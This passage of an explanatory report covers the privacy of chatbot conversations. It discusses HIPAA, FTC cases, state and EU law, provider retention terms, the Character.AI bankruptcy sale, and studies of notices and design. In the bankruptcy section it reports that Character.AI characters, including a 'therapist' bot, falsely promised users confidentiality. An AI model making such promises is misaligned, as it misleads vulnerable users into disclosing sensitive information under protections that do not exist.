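The privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) bind "covered entities", which are health insurers, most doctors, hospitals and therapists, and the clearinghouses that process their claims. They also bind "business associates", the companies that handle patients' information on behalf of a covered entity. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tells app developers that the rules do not apply to health information that anyone else holds.

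The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2016), which enforces HIPAA, published scenarios to help app developers work out whether the law applies to them. The law firm Haynes Boone summarises one in which a woman downloads a health app and enters blood sugar readings she took at home. The developer is not a business associate, because it does not hold the readings on behalf of her doctor or insurer. The same would be true if she entered an account of her panic attacks, because the developer's status does not depend on how sensitive the information is.

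An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a developer whose app is covered by HIPAA in the version it supplies to a health plan but not in the version it sells directly to the public. HHS (2019) advises that a health care provider can be liable if an app it uses to treat patients leaks their information. A person whose clinic supplies a mental health chatbot may therefore have legal protection that a neighbour who downloaded the same chatbot lacks, though the two apps look identical.

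Even where HIPAA applies, it does not guarantee secrecy. For example, a therapist may send information to an insurer to get paid, and must comply with a court order. However, American courts usually let psychotherapists refuse to reveal at trial what a patient told them. No such privilege exists for conversations with a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this in a 2025 interview and warned that a court could require the company to produce users' conversations.

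### The FTC's rule and its orders

The FTC can act against companies outside HIPAA for deceiving customers if they break their own privacy promises. It also enforces the 2009 Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires those that keep personal health records to tell their customers and the FTC when someone obtains identifiable health information without the customer's permission. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 clarified that a breach includes the company's own unauthorised sharing, for instance with an advertiser, as well as a hack.

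The rule covers only apps that can draw health information from more than one source, such as the user's own entries and a fitness tracker. A mental health app that connects to Google Fit could qualify, but an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot fits the definition poorly. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, fits it better because it lets users connect medical records. The rule also requires companies only to report breaches, not to keep information secret, and sharing that a user has agreed to is not a breach.

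BetterHelp, which connects clients with human therapists online, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that the company promised people who filled in its intake questionnaire that their information would stay private, then shared details such as their email addresses and the fact that they had sought therapy with Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo to find more customers. The FTC's order bars BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising.

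Cerebral, which offered online treatment and prescriptions, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on its website and apps had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to firms such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral had also mailed postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis.

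Neither company was selling a chatbot, but both collected the kind of information that users type into chatbots. Cerebral had reported the leak to HHS as a HIPAA breach, so even patients protected by HIPAA had lost control of their data. In both cases the information went to advertising platforms, not to the employers and insurers that the interview participants feared. The FTC brought these cases years after the sharing began, and refunds cannot make the information private again.

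### Utah and the European Union

A Utah law specifically on mental health chatbots took effect in May 2025. It forbids companies to sell or share what Utah users type, or their identifiable health information, with a few exceptions, such as sharing it with a contractor that the chatbot needs to work. Companies may not use the conversation to choose which advertisements to show, and they must label any advertisement in the chat. The chatbot must also disclose that it is not human.

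However, the law's protection is least certain for the products that most people use. It defines a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations like those with a therapist, and that either is presented by its maker as able to help with mental health or would lead a reasonable person to believe that it can. This clearly covers a purpose-built chatbot based on a language model, but not an app that only delivers scripted material. It probably does not cover a general-purpose assistant, unless a court decides that reasonable people now see it as a source of therapy. The survey evidence gives that reading some support.

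In the European Union, protection depends mainly on what the information is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about a person's physical or mental health as a special category, which companies may process only on specific grounds. For a consumer chatbot, that ground is usually the user's explicit consent. The rules also bind companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Users can demand a copy of their data and, in most circumstances, its deletion. The seven interview participants who thought that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations would have been much closer to the truth if the GDPR had covered them.

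But companies may not respect users' legal rights. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million after finding that it had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had not adequately informed them about the processing. People had been confiding in the app for years before the authority first intervened in February 2023. Explicit consent is also hard to obtain in a general-purpose chatbot, since users can mention an illness in the middle of a request for a recipe, and the company has no separate moment at which to ask.

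### What providers keep and who can read it

Within legal limits, a company's policy determines most of what happens to a conversation. The table summarises three providers' terms for individual users in late 2025. Companies revise these terms often, and the business versions of the same products have different terms.

| Provider | Does it train on conversations? | How long does it keep them? | Can people read them? |
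|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | yes, unless the user switches this off | until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | yes, for example to investigate abuse or improve the models |
| Google (Gemini) | yes, while the user's activity setting is on | 18 months by default, but up to three years for those that reviewers have seen | yes, reviewers read a sample |
| Anthropic (Claude) | only if the user's setting allows it | up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise normally up to 30 days after deletion | yes, for example when the system flags a possible breach of the rules |

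ChatGPT kept ordinary conversations in a user's account until the user deleted them, which for many people means years. Kwesi and colleagues wrote that it kept data for up to 30 days by default, but that period applied only to conversations that a user had deleted or marked as temporary.

Participants rarely mentioned the risk of human review, although Google warned Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Reviewers usually check quality or safety, and Google separated the conversations it gave them from users' accounts. That does little to protect someone who has typed their own name or described an unusual event. In August 2025 OpenAI also said that people reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer these cases to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.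 People who confide in a chatbot because they think no person is listening should know that someone sometimes reads these conversations.

Courts can also override a company's deletion promises. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, an obligation that lasted until September. In November a judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not involved in the dispute and could not have foreseen it when they decided what to type.

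### The sale of Character.AI

A company's privacy promises also depend on its survival. On Character.AI, users create and talk to characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. The platform's maker filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell its assets. The platform then had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

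Character.AI's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and its characters went further. When consumer groups tested a "therapist", it promised that everything would stay "just between you and me", according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, found that the chatbot also described itself as a "safe, confidential space" to users who asked. A language model generates such sentences because they suit the conversation. It has no power to bind the company, and nobody at the company had decided to make those promises.

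The Trustee called the actual policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested the company could sell at least some chat histories. The ambiguity matters because, under US bankruptcy law, a company whose policy ruled out passing on customers' personal information can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or after an independent privacy ombudsman has advised the court and the court has approved the sale. The Trustee asked for an ombudsman, and by 18 November the court had agreed to one, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

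Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid that others would have to beat. The contract required a court order letting users' chats move to the buyer without further consent, and the contract's privacy promises ended when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). A judge then made the company reveal that the bidder was backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

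On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject these terms. According to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026), the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to users registered as minors. The chats covered subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to a profile and an internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. The Consumer Federation of America had separately warned the judge that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

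Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a larger bid, which the company valued at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer and said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The table compares the announcement with the terms that the states had attacked.

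| Issue | Terms the states objected to | Company's announcement of 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of under-18s | part of the sale | not part of the sale, nor is their data |
| The old privacy policy | buyer need not follow it | buyer "committed" to high privacy standards |
| Requests to delete data | buyer need not honour them | no mention |
| Selling the data on | no restriction | no mention |

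Excluding minors is a real concession, but it works only if the company knows a user's age. Someone who registered at 15 with a false date of birth may still be in the adult data. On the other points, the company described what the buyer intends to do, not what it must do. A buyer that runs the app has good reason to treat its users well, but if the business fails again, the chats will be among the assets it can sell. The sale also includes the AI models, so if the company trained them on users' chats, deleting an account would not undo that training.

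The court can still add conditions to the sale. It scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December and had not ruled by 6 December, when Faisal (2026) reported on the sale in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The company expects the deal to close at the end of December if the court approves it. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a recent precedent for stricter terms. The buyer, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, agreed to follow the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

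### Which worries fit the facts

Users have good reason to fear that hackers will steal records of their feelings as well as their credit card details. In 2020 someone who had stolen the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, threatened to publish patients' notes unless they paid. Tens of thousands of people had been patients there, and most led outwardly ordinary lives. The man who thought a thief would have no interest in his worries about his weight overlooked that such notes were valuable because patients would pay to keep them private.

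The fear that an employer or insurer will see a conversation is reasonable but harder to confirm. In the FTC's cases the information went to advertisers, and in the copyright case to lawyers. An employer is more likely to learn of a conversation through a leak, a lawsuit or the user's own mistake than by buying it. In the summer of 2025, for example, conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through public links, including some about mental health, appeared in Google searches. OpenAI removed the option that let search engines find them.

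Users' clearest error is believing that a consumer chatbot owes them a therapist's confidentiality, which is false for most Americans. Hardly anyone in the interviews mentioned that a reviewer could read the conversation, a court could order the company to keep it, or a new owner could acquire it. Each of these may be unlikely in a given year, but the risk accumulates while the conversation is stored. For illustration, a 1% chance of exposure each year would become almost 10% over ten years. Lena's estimate of a 10% chance that her employer would find out may have been reasonable, though for the wrong reason.

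Some participants were instead too pessimistic. They thought precautions were pointless because companies take everything anyway, but a conversation that the provider has deleted usually can't be stolen or sold in a bankruptcy.

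## Do notices, reminders and controls change what users do?

If users weigh privacy risk against benefit but have the wrong facts, companies and lawmakers can help by giving them the right ones. If a warm conversation keeps users from weighing the two at all, better facts will do little, and protection has to come from the chatbot's design, such as deleting conversations by default. American lawmakers have instead mostly required a notice that the chatbot is not human. The effect of this notice is hard to predict, because people who confide in machines to avoid judgment may find it reassuring.

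### An experiment on two messages

In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how two short messages affect students' opinions of a chatbot. They collected 832 responses from college students through universities' online survey channels in March and April 2026. They kept 768 after excluding people who did not qualify or had answered carelessly.

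Each student imagined that their university had introduced a generative AI chatbot for general questions about stress, sleep, study pressure and where to find help. The students did not talk to a chatbot. The survey platform randomly assigned them to read this description alone, with a privacy assurance, with a boundary warning, or with both. The privacy assurance was that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect mental health data, not use identifiable information for unrelated purposes and explain how it handled information. The boundary warning was that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that people in severe or urgent distress should contact professionals or emergency services.

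The table gives the average ratings on five-point scales and the effect of each message in standard deviations (d). The paper reports d for the two largest effects, and the others were calculated from its test statistics.

| Rating | Neither message | Assurance only | Warning only | Both | Effect of assurance (d) | Effect of warning (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived privacy protection | 3.34 | 3.92 | 3.39 | 4.04 | 0.91 | 0.10 n.s. |
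| Awareness of the chatbot's limits | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 0.10 n.s. | 0.96 |
| Calibrated trust | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Willingness to use it as a supplement | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Risk of relying on it too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

"Calibrated trust" here means confidence in the chatbot as a limited tool and awareness of what it cannot do. Students who read both messages had the highest calibrated trust, 0.64 points above those who read neither. The separate gains from the two messages were 0.21 and 0.15 points, which add up to only 0.36.

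The warning had more useful effects than the assurance. It lowered the risk of overreliance and raised students' intention to seek professional help, each by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. It also made them more willing to use the chatbot as a supplement. The assurance mainly made students feel protected and more willing to use the chatbot.

However, the questions repeated much of what the messages had just told students. Students who had read that people in severe distress should contact professionals then rated whether they would do so if their own distress became severe. Their agreement shows that they accepted the advice, but it doesn't show that they would follow it when severely distressed.

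Two details in the paper are also reasons for caution. It reports that the messages reinforced each other's effects on willingness to use the chatbot and on seeking help (p = 0.041 and 0.032), but the p-values calculated from the published averages are both about 0.16. The averages are consistent with the large separate effects of each message, though. Also, exactly 192 students remained in each of the four groups, which is improbable when researchers exclude people after random assignment.

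### Reassurance without protection

The chatbot in this experiment did not exist, so the assurance described no real protection, but it still raised perceived privacy protection by about 0.6 points and willingness to use the chatbot by 0.45. A company with poor data practices could presumably get the same result by publishing the same paragraph. According to the FTC, BetterHelp promised people privacy while passing their details to advertisers.

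The students seem to have weighed the risk, at least while reading, because they became more willing when they thought it was lower. But they only read a description, with no sympathetic chatbot asking them questions, so the experiment cannot show whether people still use such information once they are talking. It also did not measure disclosure. The Berlin shopping experiment did, and it found that a harsher statement about data use made little difference to what people revealed. Statements about data may therefore affect people's opinions more than what they disclose, though the two experiments are 25 years apart and differ in almost every other way.

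Zhang and colleagues advise companies to replace broad assurances with specific facts, such as whether they store conversations, who can read them, for how long, and how users can delete them. They want users to see these facts before the chatbot invites them to confide. Their experiment tested only a broad assurance. Specific facts might well lower trust rather than raise it, since an accurate notice for Gemini in late 2025 would have mentioned human reviewers and storage for up to three years. If some users then decided not to confide, the notice would have worked, although a company that judged it by how much people used the chatbot would count it as a failure.

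### Laws that require a "not human" notice

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all of them require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Companies must state, in speech or writing, that "the user is not communicating with a human". The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law does not define when one interaction ends and the next begins. Someone who chats on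 and off all evening might therefore see several reminders or none after the first.

California's law is narrower for adults. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires a company to provide a notice only if its chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing they were talking to a human. The law does not explain how to apply this test, and Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then repeat this and suggest taking a break at least every three hours.

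| Law | Who must get the notice | How often | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | all users | at the start, then at least every three hours | since November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | anyone the chatbot would otherwise mislead | not specified | since January 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | known minors | at least every three hours, with a prompt to take a break | since January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | children | "periodically" in long conversations | from July 2027 |
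| Washington | all users | every three hours, or every hour for minors | from January 2027 |

The dates for SB 243 and Washington come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, and Washington's intervals come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces the three-hourly reminder for known minors with a broader set of duties. The reminder requirement seems to end on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect, six months before the new duties begin.

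### Do reminders change what people disclose?

A notice can correct a user's false belief about what the chatbot is, or interrupt a conversation that has become absorbing.

Few users of these chatbots seem to need reminding that a chatbot's empathy is an imitation. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* already believed this, and still shared more when they perceived empathy. Cao and colleagues therefore think reminders are unlikely to be enough.

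Supporters of reminders can accept that users already know they are talking to AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argues that these users still begin to respond as if the AI were a person with emotions, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He expects the reminder to interrupt that process before users become attached. But if people respond socially to machines out of habit, as Nass and Moon argued, the habit may return as soon as the conversation resumes.

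The closest evidence on telling users that a chatbot is an AI comes from experiments that told people at the start what they were talking to. People felt less close to an AI when Kleinert and colleagues labelled it as AI, and wrote less to a chatbot when Warren-Smith and colleagues introduced it as one. But people who believed that no person controlled a virtual interviewer were less afraid of being judged. A notice at the start could therefore make users write less but lead some of them to reveal more.

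These experiments did not test a reminder hours into a conversation. A three-hour interval looks poorly suited to protecting privacy, because people in the experiments on disclosure revealed personal matters within minutes. Character.AI's users typically spent two hours a day on the platform, so a typical user would not reach the reminder even by talking without a break. The interval makes more sense as a measure against very long sessions and emotional dependence.

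New York's wording could also mislead users about who sees their messages. No human writes the replies, but reviewers at several companies read some conversations. Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid human judgment could take the notice as confirmation that no person is involved. A notice that people may read the conversation would address the privacy risk more directly.

### Proposals that change the design

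Cao and colleagues propose settings and defaults that would protect users who are not thinking about privacy. They based these proposals on their interviews and say that others still need to evaluate them.

With adjustable empathy, users would set the chatbot's empathy on a slider, from none to extensive, and choose whether they mainly wanted validation or advice. Most participants wanted little empathy when looking up facts or working, and more when talking about personal matters. One liked a chatbot to agree with her when she was venting but not to take her side against her husband. Another wanted a limit on empathy but did not know where to set it.

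ChatGPT already lets users choose a tone, but Cao and colleagues want companies to link that choice to how much information the chatbot requests. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva found in experiments that a warm tone makes people feel closer to a chatbot, but they assigned the tone, so they did not test which one people would choose. A slider would suit careful users who set limits before they start. Lonely users may choose the warmest setting, so Cao and colleagues add that a preference for warmth should not count as permission to ask for more sensitive details.

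To ask fewer personal questions, the chatbot would respond to what users have already written if they only want to be heard. If it couldn't tell what a user wanted, it would ask whether they would like advice. If advice required more detail, it would explain why, let the user decline and offer to continue with less specific information. If someone mentioned a row with a partner, it would offer sympathy without asking what the partner did.

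There is indirect evidence that asking less would reduce disclosure. In the second experiment by Telari and colleagues, personal questions led people to reveal more, which in turn made them feel closer to the chatbot. Asking less would therefore probably make users feel somewhat less close to it. An outside auditor could check this proposal fairly easily, unlike a slider, by declining to elaborate and seeing whether the chatbot kept asking.

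Automatically deleting conversations after a fixed period reduces what a company can leak, sell or hand to a court, however careful users are about what they type. One participant suggested deleting them after a few months or a year. Another would trust a company's claim of deletion only if an independent body had verified it.

Cox and colleagues tested a chatbot's promise to forget, but not deletion itself. The promise put people at ease in a first conversation, but in a second conversation they preferred the chatbot that remembered, so returning users may dislike one that forgets. A company could address this by letting users keep a short summary and deleting the rest, although the summary would concentrate the most sensitive material.

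An "empathy label" in the chat window would display the chosen level of empathy, whether the chatbot may ask for more details or use earlier conversations, who can read the conversation, and how long the company keeps it. The nearest test is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a privacy assurance changed students' ratings of a chatbot they never used. A label has the same weakness as any other notice, because users have to look at it and think about it while they are talking.

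### What lawmakers now require for minors

For children, California and New York have gone beyond notices and changed the defaults. Under SB 1119, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations must be off unless a parent turns it on, though some rules are looser for those aged 16 and over. Sessions must end after an hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. Companies must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to feel emotion, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They may not sell what children type.

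New York's governor signed a stricter law in October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits chatbots for minors from suggesting that they have human emotions, flattering the user or asking unsolicited questions about the user's feelings. It also prohibits them from using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The law combines three proposals by Cao and colleagues (less empathy, fewer questions and less reuse of old disclosures), but the state makes the choice instead of the user.

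Safety rules can limit deletion. If a company decides that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm and notifies a parent, SB 1119 requires it to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents to threats of self-harm, but SB 1119 lets a company connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead. The choice matters because a teenager who expects a parent to find out may not mention suicidal thoughts.

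### The cost of less warmth

Some of these protections would take away what people value in the chatbots. The grieving participant interviewed by Cao and colleagues appreciated a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations about their father. In Lee's three-week experiment, students wrote the longest answers to sensitive questions when the chatbot talked in detail about its own feelings. If a person's treatment depends on describing a problem fully, a colder chatbot that collects less data may help less.

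The New York law could have this effect on apps designed to help teenagers. Its exemptions cover customer service, productivity, research assistance and firms' internal tools, but not mental health care. A generative chatbot that opened with a question about the user's mood, or asked how last week's breathing exercise had gone, would probably break the rules for minors. The state attorney general can issue further rules that might clarify this.

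Adults may lose these features too. In New York, a company can offer them only to users whose age it has checked, and in California, a company that does not establish users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. New York requires companies to offer at least one age-check method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information afterwards. People who use a chatbot for its anonymity may still hesitate at an age check.

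How much a chatbot's warmth affects its use is uncertain. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the most humanlike chatbot received only slightly more messages than the plainest one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the boundary warning even increased students' willingness to use the chatbot, so a company can add that protection without making the chatbot less warm.
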